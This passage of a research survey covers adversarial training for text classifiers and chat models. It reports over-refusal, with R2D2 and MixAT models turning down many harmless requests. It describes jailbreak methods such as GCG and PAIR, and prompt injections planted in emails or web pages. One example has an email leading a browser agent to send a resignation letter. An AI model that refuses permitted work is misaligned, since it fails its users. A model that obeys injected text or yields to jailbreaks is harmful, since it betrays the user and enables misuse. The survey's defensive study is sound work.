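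Random noise inside the model can also make the attacker's search harder. *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* added noise to the internal vectors of a FreeLB model and raised its accuracy on AG News under TextFooler from 49.9% to 63.2%. DiffuseDef adds noise to the encoder's output, removes it with a small extra network and averages ten results. It reached 84.5% on top of FreeLB++ and 80.3% without any adversarial training, so most of the gain came from what happens at prediction time. When Li, Zhou and colleagues gave the attacker access to gradients, accuracy fell to 59.4%. That is still far above the 19.6% of FreeLB++ alone, so part of the protection is probably real. An attacker who repeated each query and averaged the answers would recover some of the signal that the noise hides.

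### Miscalibration

Extreme overconfidence can hide the same signal. In the one-token sentiment example, the original word has a score of 1.5 and one of its synonyms has a score of 0.6. Swapping them lowers the probability of "positive" from 0.82 to 0.65, a drop that an attacker can easily see. Multiplying every score by 20 changes no predictions, because a positive score stays positive. But the same swap now lowers the probability only from almost exactly 1 to 0.999994, so a search for large drops will find none.

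Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) showed in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* how much overconfidence can inflate measured robustness. They made a DeBERTa classifier for short film reviews extremely confident by dividing its scores by a small number, called the temperature. Accuracy under the TextFooler attack rose from 17.8% to 54.4%, although the classifier made the same predictions as before. Accuracy fell back to 17.8% when the attacker rescaled the scores to a normal range, searched for altered texts on the rescaled model, and applied those texts to the overconfident one.

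Extreme confidence can also arise by accident. Raina and colleagues traced the overconfidence of one published training method to the way it rescales gradients. When they added this rescaling to PGD on embeddings, accuracy under TextFooler appeared to be 58.0%, but it was 17.7% after recalibration.

This kind of miscalibration inflates accuracy under attack, but the ordinary versions of these methods seem to have little of it. PGD without gradient rescaling had an average confidence of 97.6%, close to the undefended model's 97.1%. Under TextFooler, this version of PGD had an accuracy of 19.9% and FreeLB had 19.5%, both only about two points above the undefended model. Wang and Lin later found a similarly small gain for FreeLB.

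The best results in Wang and Lin's comparison are harder to trust. They came from two methods that divide the model's logits by a temperature of about 10 during training. The model learns to produce larger logits as a result, so it becomes overconfident if the division is dropped at test time. On short film reviews with DeBERTa, the simpler of these methods raised accuracy under TextFooler from 9.9% to 47.8%. Raina and colleagues tested a similar method on the same reviews, with a temperature of 200 and recalibration before the attack, and accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.8%. Wang and Lin mention no recalibration, so much of their 38-point gain may not be real robustness. The eight-point gain in Raina and colleagues' test is still larger than FreeLB's gain there.

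### Knowing the attacker's synonyms

Li and colleagues also measured how much SAFER, DNE and ASCC gain on AG News when they use the same synonym list as the attacker, as they usually did in their designers' own tests. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and the scores for SAFER are averages.

| Method | TextFooler, own list | TextFooler, attacker's list | Clean, own list | Clean, attacker's list |
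|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 31.8 | 46.6 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| DNE | 28.7 | 44.9 | 93.9 | 93.4 |
| ASCC | 28.2 | 39.0 | 92.3 | 91.4 |

Giving the attacker and defender the same synonym list raised accuracy under attack by 11 to 16 points. Results with a shared list are therefore too high, because a defender can't control which synonyms a real attacker uses. Results with separate lists may also be slightly high, because the two lists overlapped. For words that appeared in both, the attacker's list included 73% of the defender's synonyms.

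FreeLB++ needs no synonym list, and its 51.5% beats all three methods even when they use the attacker's list. This is the best evidence in the benchmark for perturbing embeddings in all directions instead of only towards known synonyms, at least when the perturbations are large. The comparison covers only TextFooler on one dataset and excludes the BERT-Attack results, where FreeLB++ was weaker.

### Attacks that change the meaning

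Chiang and Lee found that invalid attack texts are common. These texts bias accuracy under attack downwards, because the test counts an error even when a model is right to change its answer.

Morris and colleagues tuned a stricter version of TextFooler to human judgement. It requires a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, compared with 0.84 in the benchmark by Li and colleagues. It also requires closer word vectors and includes a grammar check. The table compares the success rates of the two versions against undefended BERT.

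| Dataset | TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Short film reviews | 86.6 | 10.6 |
| SNLI | 94.5 | 7.2 |
| MNLI | 95.1 | 14.8 |

Requiring closer words had the largest effect. Without this requirement, the attack's success rate on short film reviews rose from 10.6% to 52.9%, while removing the grammar check raised it only to 11.6%. People also detected the stricter attack's changes less often. When shown a mix of real and altered reviews, they told them apart 58.8% of the time, compared with 69.2% for TextFooler and 50% expected from guessing.

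On IMDB, the stricter attack succeeded against undefended BERT 13.9% of the time, while TextFooler succeeded against FreeLB++ 51.0% of the time in Li and colleagues' benchmark. The strictness of an attack can therefore affect its success rate more than whether the model has a defence.

Invalid texts can distort the ranking of defences as well as their scores. When "baffling" replaces "riveting", a model counts as robust if it still predicts "positive". A method can therefore look robust when it has only made the model less sensitive to meaning. High clean accuracy, which FreeLB++ has, is some reassurance, since a model that ignored important words would usually make more mistakes on ordinary text. But neither Li and colleagues nor Morris and colleagues ran the stricter attack on models trained with FreeLB, TA-VAT or FreeLB++, so neither study measured how much these methods help against substitutions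 that readers would accept as faithful.

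## How is adversarial training applied to large generative models?

The defences described so far protect classifiers, which choose among a few labels. A large generative model writes free text, and its developers want it to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input written to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse. Adversarial training aims to make the model refuse even when someone has altered the request.

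For a generative model, adversarial training searches for the perturbation that makes one particular harmful answer, written in advance, most likely. In a classifier with two labels, lowering the probability of the right label always raises the probability of the wrong one. But a generative model has a practically unlimited number of possible answers, so a perturbation that only makes a refusal less likely may just produce gibberish. Once the search has found a perturbation, training lowers the probability of the harmful answer and raises the probability of a refusal. A model could do both by refusing everything, so most methods add a separate term that rewards useful answers to ordinary requests.

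### R2D2: searching over tokens

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark of 510 harmful requests and a defence called Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2). R2D2 trains the model against greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), an attack that searches for a string of tokens that makes the harmful answer more likely when added after the request. Finding one such string for a model with seven billion parameters takes about 20 minutes on an A100, a graphics card for data centres, so the full search is too slow to run for every training batch.

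R2D2 spreads the search over the whole of training instead.

1. Keep a pool of 180 attacked requests, each paired with a harmful target answer.
2. For each update, draw eight of them at random and continue their searches for five steps on the current model.
3. Update the model on the results.
4. After every 50 updates, reset a fifth of the pool so that the attacks stay varied.

Mazeika and colleagues took the idea of persistent attacks for R2D2 from FreeAT. Unlike FreeAT, R2D2 resumes each search on the same input, so the string from the previous search is a sensible starting point.

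The loss has three parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\underbrace{-\log\big(1-f_\theta(t\mid x)\big)}_{\text{away}}\;\underbrace{-\,\log f_\theta(t_{\text{refusal}}\mid x)}_{\text{toward}}\;+\;\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}.$$

Here $f_\theta(t\mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives the harmful answer $t$ to the attacked request $x$, and $t_{\text{refusal}}$ is a fixed refusal. The away term penalises the harmful answer and the toward term rewards the refusal. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary fine-tuning loss on a set of harmless conversations.

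Mazeika and colleagues trained Mistral 7B this way, following the recipe for Zephyr 7B, a chat model built on the same base. Training took 16 hours on eight A100s. GCG succeeded on 5.9% of requests against the resulting model, compared with 31.8% for Llama 2 7B Chat. An attack counted as successful if a separate classifier judged that the model tried to do what the request asked. R2D2 improved on plain Zephyr under every attack tested, but the gain was smaller for attacks unlike GCG, such as PAIR, which produces readable rewordings. On MT-Bench, which rates conversation out of ten, the model scored 6.0, half a point below Mistral's own chat model.

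### CAT: back to the embeddings

Shifting embeddings is much faster than searching over tokens. Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, asked whether training on such shifts would also protect a generative model against attacks made of real text. Their first method, CAT, minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y,\hat y)\in\mathcal{D}}\Big[-\log f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)+\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)\Big]\;-\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_u}\Big[\log f_\theta(y\mid x)\Big].$$

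The first average is over harmful requests $x$, each with a refusal $y$ (always "Sorry, I can't do that") and a harmful answer $\hat y$. The second is over a set $\mathcal{D}_u$ of ordinary conversations, with seven of these for every harmful request. The perturbation is the one that makes the harmful answer most likely:

$$\delta=\arg\max_{\delta'}\;\log f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta')\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta'_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every token } i.$$

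Ten gradient steps approximate it, as in PGD.

The radius $\varepsilon$ applies to each token separately and is a fraction of the average norm of the model's embeddings. That fraction was 0.05 for Mistral and Llama 2 and 0.075 for Zephyr. For Gemma and Phi-3-Mini, the paper gives 0.1 in one place and 0.3 in another. Each token can move by up to $\varepsilon$ however long the request is, whereas FreeLB limits the whole perturbation to a single ball. The norm of the whole perturbation can therefore grow with the square root of the number of tokens, to about 4.5 times $\varepsilon$ for 20 tokens and 14 times $\varepsilon$ for 200.

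CAT and R2D2 use different away terms. R2D2's term, $-\log(1-p)$, is nearly flat once the probability $p$ of the harmful answer is small, and at $p=0.01$ it is already down to 0.01. CAT's term, $\log p$, is −4.6 at that point and keeps falling without limit, so training can always lower the loss by making the harmful answer less likely. Xhonneux and colleagues found that this term tended to dominate and that the resulting models stopped answering harmless requests. They therefore set cut-offs beyond which further improvement in the toward or away term counts for almost nothing. They also tried R2D2's term, but could not find a model that was both robust and still useful.

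R2D2 uses 2,570 forward and backward passes to generate one adversarial example. Each of the five search steps runs the model on 512 candidate strings plus the current one, and does one backward pass. CAT uses 20 passes, ten forward and ten backward. For training as a whole, Xhonneux and colleagues report a reduction of at least 299-fold.

### CAPO: doing without ordinary conversations

Their second method, CAPO, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before training, $f_{\theta_0}$. It is an adversarial version of identity preference optimisation, which trains a model to prefer one answer to another by a fixed margin. The quantity it controls is

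$$h=\log\frac{f_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{f_\theta(\hat y\mid x+\delta)}{f_{\theta_0}(\hat y\mid x)},$$

and training minimises the average of $\left(h-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$. The value of $h$ measures how much more strongly the model favours the refusal under attack than the original model did without one. With $\beta=0.25$, the target is 2, which means that the ratio of the refusal's probability to the harmful answer's should rise by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4.

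CAPO's loss squares the distance from a target, so it penalises overshooting as well as falling short, and making refusals ever more likely does not keep lowering the loss. CAPO can therefore train without ordinary conversations. But the target is relative to the original model's probabilities. If the original model assigned the harmful answer a hundred times the probability of the refusal, the harmful answer would still be more likely after the model reached the target.

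### Does robustness to shifted embeddings carry over to text?

Xhonneux and colleagues tested models from five families, with two to seven billion parameters, on the first 40 requests in the HarmBench test set. The table gives attack success rates in per cent for GCG and two attacks that produce readable text, AutoDAN and PAIR. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge, scored in per cent.

| Model | Training | GCG | AutoDAN | PAIR | MMLU | MT-Bench |
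|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | None | 25 | 12.5 | 40 | 69.4 | 8.14 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAT | 5 | 2.5 | 40 | 67.3 | 7.39 |
| Phi-3-Mini | CAPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 67.2 | 7.53 |
| Gemma 2B | None | 70 | 12.5 | 27.5 | 38.9 | 5.76 |
| Gemma 2B | CAT | 5 | 5 | 15 | 38.3 | 4.64 |
| Gemma 2B | CAPO | 17.5 | 5 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 4.58 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 87.5 | 65 | 90 | 54.3 | 6.74 |
| Mistral 7B | CAT | 17.5 | 0 | 77.5 | 50.7 | 5.81 |
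| Zephyr 7B | None | 75 | 60 | 87.5 | 60.3 | 7.28 |
| Zephyr 7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 10 | 56.7 | 5.51 |
| Llama 2 7B | None | 42.5 | 10 | 0 | 43.2 | 6.27 |
| Llama 2 7B | CAT | 5 | 0 | 0 | 43.0 | 6.04 |

Training on shifted embeddings clearly protected these models against GCG, an attack not used in training. This protection was much stronger than FreeLB's against word substitutions. Protection against PAIR was uneven, as CAT did not help Phi-3-Mini and helped Mistral only a little. The models lost at most four points on MMLU, but their conversational ability declined more, with Zephyr losing nearly 1.8 points on MT-Bench's 10-point scale.

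On a test of 40 requests, each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. A model that fails on 7% of such requests would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty.

The gain came from the perturbations. When Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma and Phi-3-Mini with the same preference loss but no attack, GCG's success changed by one request in 40, down for Gemma and up for Phi-3-Mini. In a preliminary test, a single search step did as well as ten. It cut GCG's success on Gemma by 62.5 percentage points, compared with 52.5 for ten-step CAPO, though accuracy on ordinary benchmarks fell slightly further.

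They also report a correlation of 0.99 between how well models resist shifted embeddings and how well they resist GCG, and suggest that the fast embedding test could stand in for the slower GCG test. This correlation rests on only four models, all versions of Gemma trained with CAPO. The number of models can be inferred from the reported p-value of 0.0075. With four data points, the two-sided p-value is exactly one minus the correlation, so a p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9925. With five points, a correlation of 0.99 would have a p-value of about 0.001. The correlation also compares losses rather than success rates, and it does not cover PAIR, where the main results show that robustness fails to carry over.

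When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the radius, which limits how far the attack can move the embeddings, the attack broke every model. This shows that the gradients could still guide the attack, so the models had not simply masked the gradient signal the way the overconfident classifiers studied by Raina and colleagues did. It also shows that the protection ends somewhere outside the radius.

### Refusing the style of a request

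Xhonneux and colleagues noticed while chatting with the R2D2 model that it refused "Tell me a story" but answered "Could you please tell me a story?" It also refused a harmful request phrased as a command but answered it when phrased politely. Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands, so the model had learned to refuse requests based on their grammatical form as well as their content.

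One test for over-refusal used 40 harmless requests written in the style of HarmBench, such as "Explain how to bake a chocolate cake". The R2D2 model answered 42.5% of them. Phi-3-Mini answered 65% after CAT, which used the same training data as R2D2, and 90% after CAPO. The other CAT and CAPO models answered at least 95%.

Standard ability tests had missed this over-refusal because they usually present questions as bare text. Safety tests use the chat format, which puts markers around the user's message, and models can behave quite differently in the two formats. Given 5,700 MMLU questions in the chat format, plain Zephyr refused none, the R2D2 model refused 308 and the CAT version of Zephyr refused 217, only moderately fewer than R2D2. The two CAPO models refused none and two, so the fixed margin seems to limit over-refusal better than the cut-offs do.

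### Latent adversarial training: perturbing the hidden layers

An attack can also perturb a model's hidden layers. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) build on evidence that fine-tuning tends to suppress unwanted abilities without removing them. They hypothesise that perturbing hidden layers acts more directly on these abilities, because hidden layers represent text more abstractly than embeddings do.

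If $f_\theta$ is the part of the model up to some layer and $g_\theta$ is the rest, the attacker looks for

$$\delta=\arg\min_{\|\delta'\|_2\le\varepsilon}\;\mathcal{L}\big(g_\theta(f_\theta(x)+\delta'),\,\tilde y\big),$$

where $\tilde y$ is the harmful answer, and the model then learns to refuse under that perturbation. In practice, Sheshadri and colleagues perturb four layers at once (the 8th, 16th, 24th and 30th), each with its own limit, and only at the positions of the request. They add this to embedding-space training of the kind Xhonneux and colleagues use.

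Their experiments with Llama 3 8B separate the effect of refusal training from that of the perturbations. The table gives attack success rates as percentages. For the two trained versions, each figure is the mean of three training runs. The average covers six attacks.

| Training | PAIR | GCG | Average of six attacks | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 19.7 | 19.6 | 63.8 |
| Refusal training, no perturbation | 14.3 | 3.9 | 6.0 | 63.9 |
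| Embedding and latent perturbations | 3.3 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 61.3 |

Refusal training without any perturbation produced about three quarters of the total improvement. This conflicts with Xhonneux and colleagues, who found that training without attacks gave no protection. The two experiments used different losses and models, and Sheshadri and colleagues generated varied refusals, while CAPO used a single fixed sentence. Any of these differences could explain the discrepancy. Adding perturbations improved the results further, and it was necessary for any improvement against PAIR, where refusal training alone made the model slightly easier to attack.

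On Llama 2, the combined method matched or beat R2D2 on all but one measure, with over 700 times fewer passes and about 36 times fewer hours of computation. The reduction in hours is much smaller than the reduction in passes, partly because hardware can process many of R2D2's candidate strings in parallel. Sheshadri and colleagues could still jailbreak the Llama 3 model by hand, though they found it relatively difficult.

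### MixAT: shifting the embeddings of reworded requests

CAT's weakness against PAIR suggests that a small ball around a request does not reach its rewordings. A paraphrase changes most of the tokens, and often their number. Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, therefore move the ball. For half of the training batches, they first replace the request with an adversarial paraphrase written by a language model, then search for a perturbation around it. The permitted inputs are

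$$\mathcal{N}(x)=\{\,x'+\delta:\;x'\in\mathcal{R}(x),\;\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon\,\},$$

where $\mathcal{R}(x)$ is the set of paraphrases of $x$. The other batches use the plain request, as in CAT. Without these, the model becomes less reliable at refusing harmful requests that come with no disguise.

Dékány and colleagues also introduced a stricter measure, the share of requests for which at least one attack in a set succeeds, because a real attacker can try several methods and needs only one to work. On a released CAT version of Zephyr, no single attack succeeded on more than 42.5% of requests, but at least one succeeded on 70%. The table gives this measure for seven kinds of test input, again on 40 HarmBench requests, and the share of harmless requests that each model answered in XSTest, a set of 250 questions designed to catch over-refusal. All figures are percentages.

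| Training | Zephyr 7B, any attack | Zephyr 7B, answered | Llama 3 8B, any attack | Llama 3 8B, answered | Qwen2.5 32B, any attack | Qwen2.5 32B, answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 98.8 | 90 | 98.0 | 100 | 98.8 |
| CAT | 67.5 | 50.0 | 82.5 | 48.4 | 82.5 | 42.0 |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5 | 94.0 | 70 | 84.4 | 100 | 92.0 |
| MixAT | 15 | 74.0 | 25 | 40.0 | 7.5 | 47.2 |

MixAT was far more robust than either of the two methods it combines. (For Zephyr, the paper's text gives an attack success rate of 12.5%, but its results table gives 15%.) Combining the methods in one perturbation also worked better than alternating between them, which left a rate of 22.5% on Zephyr and 37.5% on Llama 3.

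On Llama 3 and Qwen, MixAT models refused more than half of the harmless requests. Dékány and colleagues describe MixAT's trade-off between robustness and usefulness as the best among the methods they compared. This is fair for Zephyr, where MixAT beat CAT on both measures, but on Llama 3 it answered fewer harmless requests than CAT did. The embedding shifts seem to cause most of the over-refusal, since training on paraphrases alone caused much less of it in all three models. MixAT trains with LoRA, which keeps its weight changes separate from the original model, so scaling them down after training may help. On Zephyr, keeping between half and all of the change gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness.

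Generating new attacks during training helped here too, as it did for classifiers. When Dékány and colleagues instead generated all the attacks in advance, on the model before adversarial training, the share of requests open to at least one attack rose from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3. Adding some GCG strings to the training mix lowered the share to 7.5% on Zephyr and 15% on Llama 3, but raised the estimated cost of training Zephyr from about $11 to $80. They estimated the cost of CAT at $20 and R2D2 at $192.

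Dékány and colleagues' results also cast doubt on some earlier comparisons. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded against R2D2 60% of the time (40% according to their text) and against the CAT version of Zephyr 10% of the time. Dékány and colleagues attacked released versions of both and found the reverse, with 7.5% for R2D2 and 42.5% for CAT. PAIR uses a second language model to write its attacks, so differences in how the two teams ran it may explain the discrepancy. Latent adversarial training did not reproduce well either. At least one attack succeeded on 40% of requests against the released Llama 3 model, but on 67.5% against a version retrained with the public code. Retraining Zephyr produced either a helpful model that was easy to attack or a more robust one that was badly damaged.

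All these tests use one answer per request, but a deployed chatbot usually samples its answers at random. Dékány and colleagues sampled ten answers from the Llama 3 MixAT model for each attacked request. Making the sampling more random barely changed the average attack success rate but raised the chance that at least one of the ten answers was harmful.

### WARDEN: giving hard examples more weight

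CAT, CAPO and MixAT all average the loss evenly over a batch. WARDEN, the method for weighting training examples from *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, leaves the attack unchanged and replaces this average. It minimises the worst weighted average over all weightings close to the even one, where the Kullback–Leibler divergence measures closeness and $\epsilon$ is the largest divergence allowed. By convex duality, this becomes

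$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\;\left\{\lambda\epsilon+(\lambda+\kappa)\,\log\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\exp\!\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}_i}{\lambda+\kappa}\right)\right\},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the adversarial loss on the $i$-th of $n$ examples and $\kappa$ is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable.

The gradient of this expression weights each example in proportion to $\exp(\mathcal{L}_i/(\lambda+\kappa))$. For three examples with losses of 0.5, 1 and 3, the weights are nearly equal when $\lambda+\kappa=10$, at 0.30, 0.32 and 0.38. With $\lambda+\kappa=1$, they are 0.07, 0.11 and 0.82, so the hardest example dominates the update. One version of WARDEN learns $\lambda$ along with the model. The other solves for the best $\lambda$ at every step, which takes little computation because only one number is unknown.

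The paper reports the average success rate of plain harmful requests, jailbreaks written by people, AutoDAN and GCG. The last columns show the share of Xhonneux and colleagues' 40 harmless requests that each model answered. WARDEN here is the version that solves for $\lambda$, except in the rows marked "learned".

| Model and base method | Attack success, base | Attack success, WARDEN | Answered, base | Answered, WARDEN |
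|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, CAPO | 44.1 | 20.6 | 97.5 | 95 |
| Zephyr 7B, CAPO | 22.6 | 12.1 | 97.5 | 47.5 |
| Mistral 7B, CAT | 10.0 | 5.8 | 100 | 95 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT | 6.3 | 4.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3 8B, CAT (learned) | 6.3 | 0 | 100 | 65 |
| Llama 3 8B, MixAT (learned) | 3.1 | 1.3 | 90 | 100 |

WARDEN helped most where the base method left attack success highest, especially with CAPO on Mistral. Mistral had little safety training, and CAPO sets its target relative to the starting model, which may be why so many weaknesses remained. On Llama 2, which is well trained to refuse, CAPO alone brought attack success to zero. Two of the largest improvements came with heavy over-refusal, so part of those gains may come from the model refusing more requests of all kinds.

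The results depend on the strength of the reweighting. With $\lambda$ fixed at 5, CAPO on Mistral had an average attack success rate of 53.6%, which was worse than without reweighting. Increasing $\epsilon$ helped up to about 0.1 but hurt beyond that, probably because a few extreme examples dominated training.

The averages are also low partly because of the choice of attacks. The four inputs exclude PAIR and the two other rewording attacks that Dékány and colleagues used, each of which had succeeded on at least 40% of requests against the released CAT version of Zephyr. WARDEN can only give more weight to failures that its base method finds, and the paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee robustness to other kinds of attack.

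### Training against prompt injection in deployed models

Companies have published more about adversarial training against prompt injection than against jailbreaks. In a prompt injection, an attacker targets the user by hiding instructions in a web page or email, which the user's AI agent then reads and follows. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic describe adversarial training that uses text attacks, as R2D2 does, rather than shifted embeddings.

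Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the fullest account of adversarial training on a large generative model. The company first generated many realistic conversations in which the model uses tools such as email. It then ran automated attacks to find hidden instructions that made the model leak private information. For each successful attack, it added a warning to the prompt and generated new responses. It kept only those that ignored the injection and did what the user had asked, and fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 on them. It also used reinforcement learning against attacks.

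The company then ran new attacks on the new model. The training data had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. The TAP and Actor-Critic attacks use natural language, while Beam Search uses strings of random-looking tokens. The table shows attack success rates in per cent.

| Scenario | Attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email | TAP | 99.8 | 53.6 |
| Email | Actor-Critic | 66.2 | 40.8 |
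| Email | Beam Search | 74.8 | 4.2 |
| Calendar | TAP | 100 | 94.6 |
| Calendar | Actor-Critic | 96.8 | 59.6 |
| Calendar | Beam Search | 98.6 | 0 |

Google DeepMind describes this as a reduction of about 47% on average. The figures fall by 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%, which is a relative reduction of about 53%. As with CAT, protection was strong against odd strings of tokens and weak against fluent language. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of adversarial training, because the two models differ in many other ways. Google DeepMind suspects that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made the natural-language attacks harder to defend against. If so, the table understates the effect of the training.

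Adversarial training looked far more effective when tested on old attacks. On 1,799 prompts containing injections optimised against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% to 18%. Google DeepMind writes that it would have drawn the wrong conclusion from this test alone. The problem is widespread. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) found that most of 12 published defences, some of them trained on attacks, failed against attackers who adapted to them.

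Adversarial training worked much better when combined with a warning in the prompt not to reveal private information. Adding the warning cut TAP's success in the calendar scenario from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had cut it to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0 without adversarial training, so the warning accounted for most of the reduction in this case. The warning can also get in the way when users want an agent to share their details.

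OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes a continuous version of this process for the agent in its Atlas browser. OpenAI says it used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections. Before settling on an attack, this model can try it in a simulator and see how the agent reasons and acts in response, which outsiders can't do. In one attack it found, an email in the user's inbox led the agent to send a resignation letter when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI trains new versions of the agent against the best attacks, prioritizing those that still succeed, and has released one such version to all Atlas users. It doesn't report attack success rates before and after this training, and it says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

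Anthropic trains its Claude models with reinforcement learning on simulated web pages that contain prompt injections, rewarding them for recognising and ignoring the injections. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an attacker with 100 attempts per scenario succeeded 8.0% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 and 13.8% against the earlier Sonnet 4.5. Classifiers that scan incoming content, together with other safeguards, lowered these rates to 1.4% and 1.9%.

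By 2026, that style of test had become too easy. Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available* reports that no attack in the company's original evaluation worked against its newer models, even without extra safeguards. Anthropic therefore moved to stronger attacks from professional testers. Of those that reached the model, 17.6% succeeded against Opus 4.5 and 3.8% against Opus 5. With the safeguards on, none succeeded against Opus 5 and 0.3% succeeded against Fable 5. Anthropic adds every successful attack to a library that it uses to train later models. The library is similar to R2D2's pool, but it also includes attacks from people and real incidents.

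Attack success also fell in a general test by the security firm Gray Swan, though not as close to zero as in Anthropic's own browser tests. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0% against Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Each new Claude model is also more capable than the last, and Anthropic has not separated the effect of adversarial training from that of added capability.

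## Why do large robustness gaps remain?

Even after FreeLB++ training, TextFooler fools BERT on about half of the texts it tries, and chatbots trained on shifted embeddings still answer some reworded harmful requests. Researchers have blamed perturbations too short to reach real words, the huge number of texts an attacker can write, training sets that miss much of ordinary language, and the loss of usefulness and extra computation that more robustness would involve. These explanations could all be partly true, but some experiments help distinguish them.

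### Do shifted embeddings reach real words?

Zhu and colleagues argue that an adversary that shifts embeddings is "strictly stronger" than one that edits text, but this holds only if the permitted shifts are large enough to reach the embeddings of the words an attacker substitutes. Their method, FreeLB, keeps its shifts small to preserve the text's meaning.

In the one-token sentiment classifier, the original word is at (1.0, 0.5) and scores 1.5. Within a radius of 0.5, the score never falls below 0.38. Suppose the attacker's list contains a synonym at (0.2, 0.8). Its score is 2 × 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.4, so substituting it flips the prediction. The synonym is $\sqrt{0.8^2+0.3^2}$, or about 0.85, away from the original word, so a search within that radius never reaches it.

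Training inside the ball can still help outside it, because lowering the loss at the edge usually increases the distance at which the prediction flips. In the example, that distance is 0.67 and would have to exceed 0.85 to protect the synonym. This may happen, but the training objective doesn't require it.

Token embeddings are far apart compared with some of the perturbation radii in use. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) measured the distance from each of the 30,522 token embeddings in BERT-tiny, a very small version of BERT, to its nearest neighbour. It defined distance as the largest difference in any single entry. The median was 0.106, and the closest pair was 0.030 apart. SMART and ALUM let each entry move by only 0.00001. If larger versions of BERT have similar spacing, even the closest pair is about 3,000 times as far apart as those two methods let an entry move.

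The comparison with FreeLB is less direct because FreeLB's radius limits the Euclidean length of the shift over a whole text. BERT-tiny's embeddings have 128 entries, so two embeddings that differ by at most 0.106 in any entry are between 0.11 and 1.2 apart in Euclidean distance. A radius of 0.6 might reach the nearest token if the whole shift went into one word, but it could not cover an attack that changes 13 words by 0.5 each, which has a combined length of 1.8. Radii also don't carry over between models. Abouzaid and colleagues used FreeLB's published radii on Llama 3 8B, whose embeddings may be on a different scale from those of the models Zhu and colleagues chose the radii for.

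The nearest token is often not a synonym, and attackers usually look for synonyms in a different embedding space. *Adversarial Training with Fast Gradient Projection Method against Synonym Substitution* (2020), for example, counts two words as synonyms if they are within 0.5 of each other in a set of word vectors adjusted to keep antonyms apart. That distance does not correspond to any fixed distance in BERT's embeddings.

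Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024) argue in *SemRoDe* that swapping a word causes a large shift, which varies with the pair of words and often exceeds the limit used in training. They therefore train on texts altered by attack programs, with a penalty that draws the model's final vectors for original and altered texts together. But training on real words brings back the problem of choosing which ones to use. When they compared four common sources of substitutes, the lists from any two overlapped by only 1.6% to 10.4%. Li and colleagues had reported a 73% overlap between two of the same sources, so the teams probably counted different things. If the low figures are right, a defender who trains on one list will face mostly unfamiliar substitutes from an attacker who uses another.

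In large generative models, too, most token swaps seem to fall outside the range that a model tolerates. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) estimated this range from the first layer, where a change to the input can have the same effect as a change to the weights, so a model that tolerates the weight change must also tolerate the input change. Only a small fraction of swaps had a negligible effect on the output. The estimate is rough because it ignores later layers. The paper also points out that this sensitivity lets a model respond differently to different inputs.

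Short shifts may not fully explain the gaps. In Li and colleagues' tests, raising PGD's radius above 0.1 to allow longer shifts brought little further gain, though this was partly because the number of steps then limited how long the shifts could be.

A larger ball can also include words that aren't synonyms. In the film-review model of Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good" before adversarial training. A ball around "good" that is large enough to include its synonyms might therefore include "bad", and training would push the model to treat both as praise. Searching only between synonyms avoids this, but it requires a synonym list.

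### A theory of why shifted embeddings help

The mismatch argument fits chatbots less well. GCG adds new tokens after a request, and shifting the embeddings of the original tokens can't reproduce that. Yet CAT, which trains only on such shifts, greatly reduced GCG's success. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) gives the first theoretical explanation of this.

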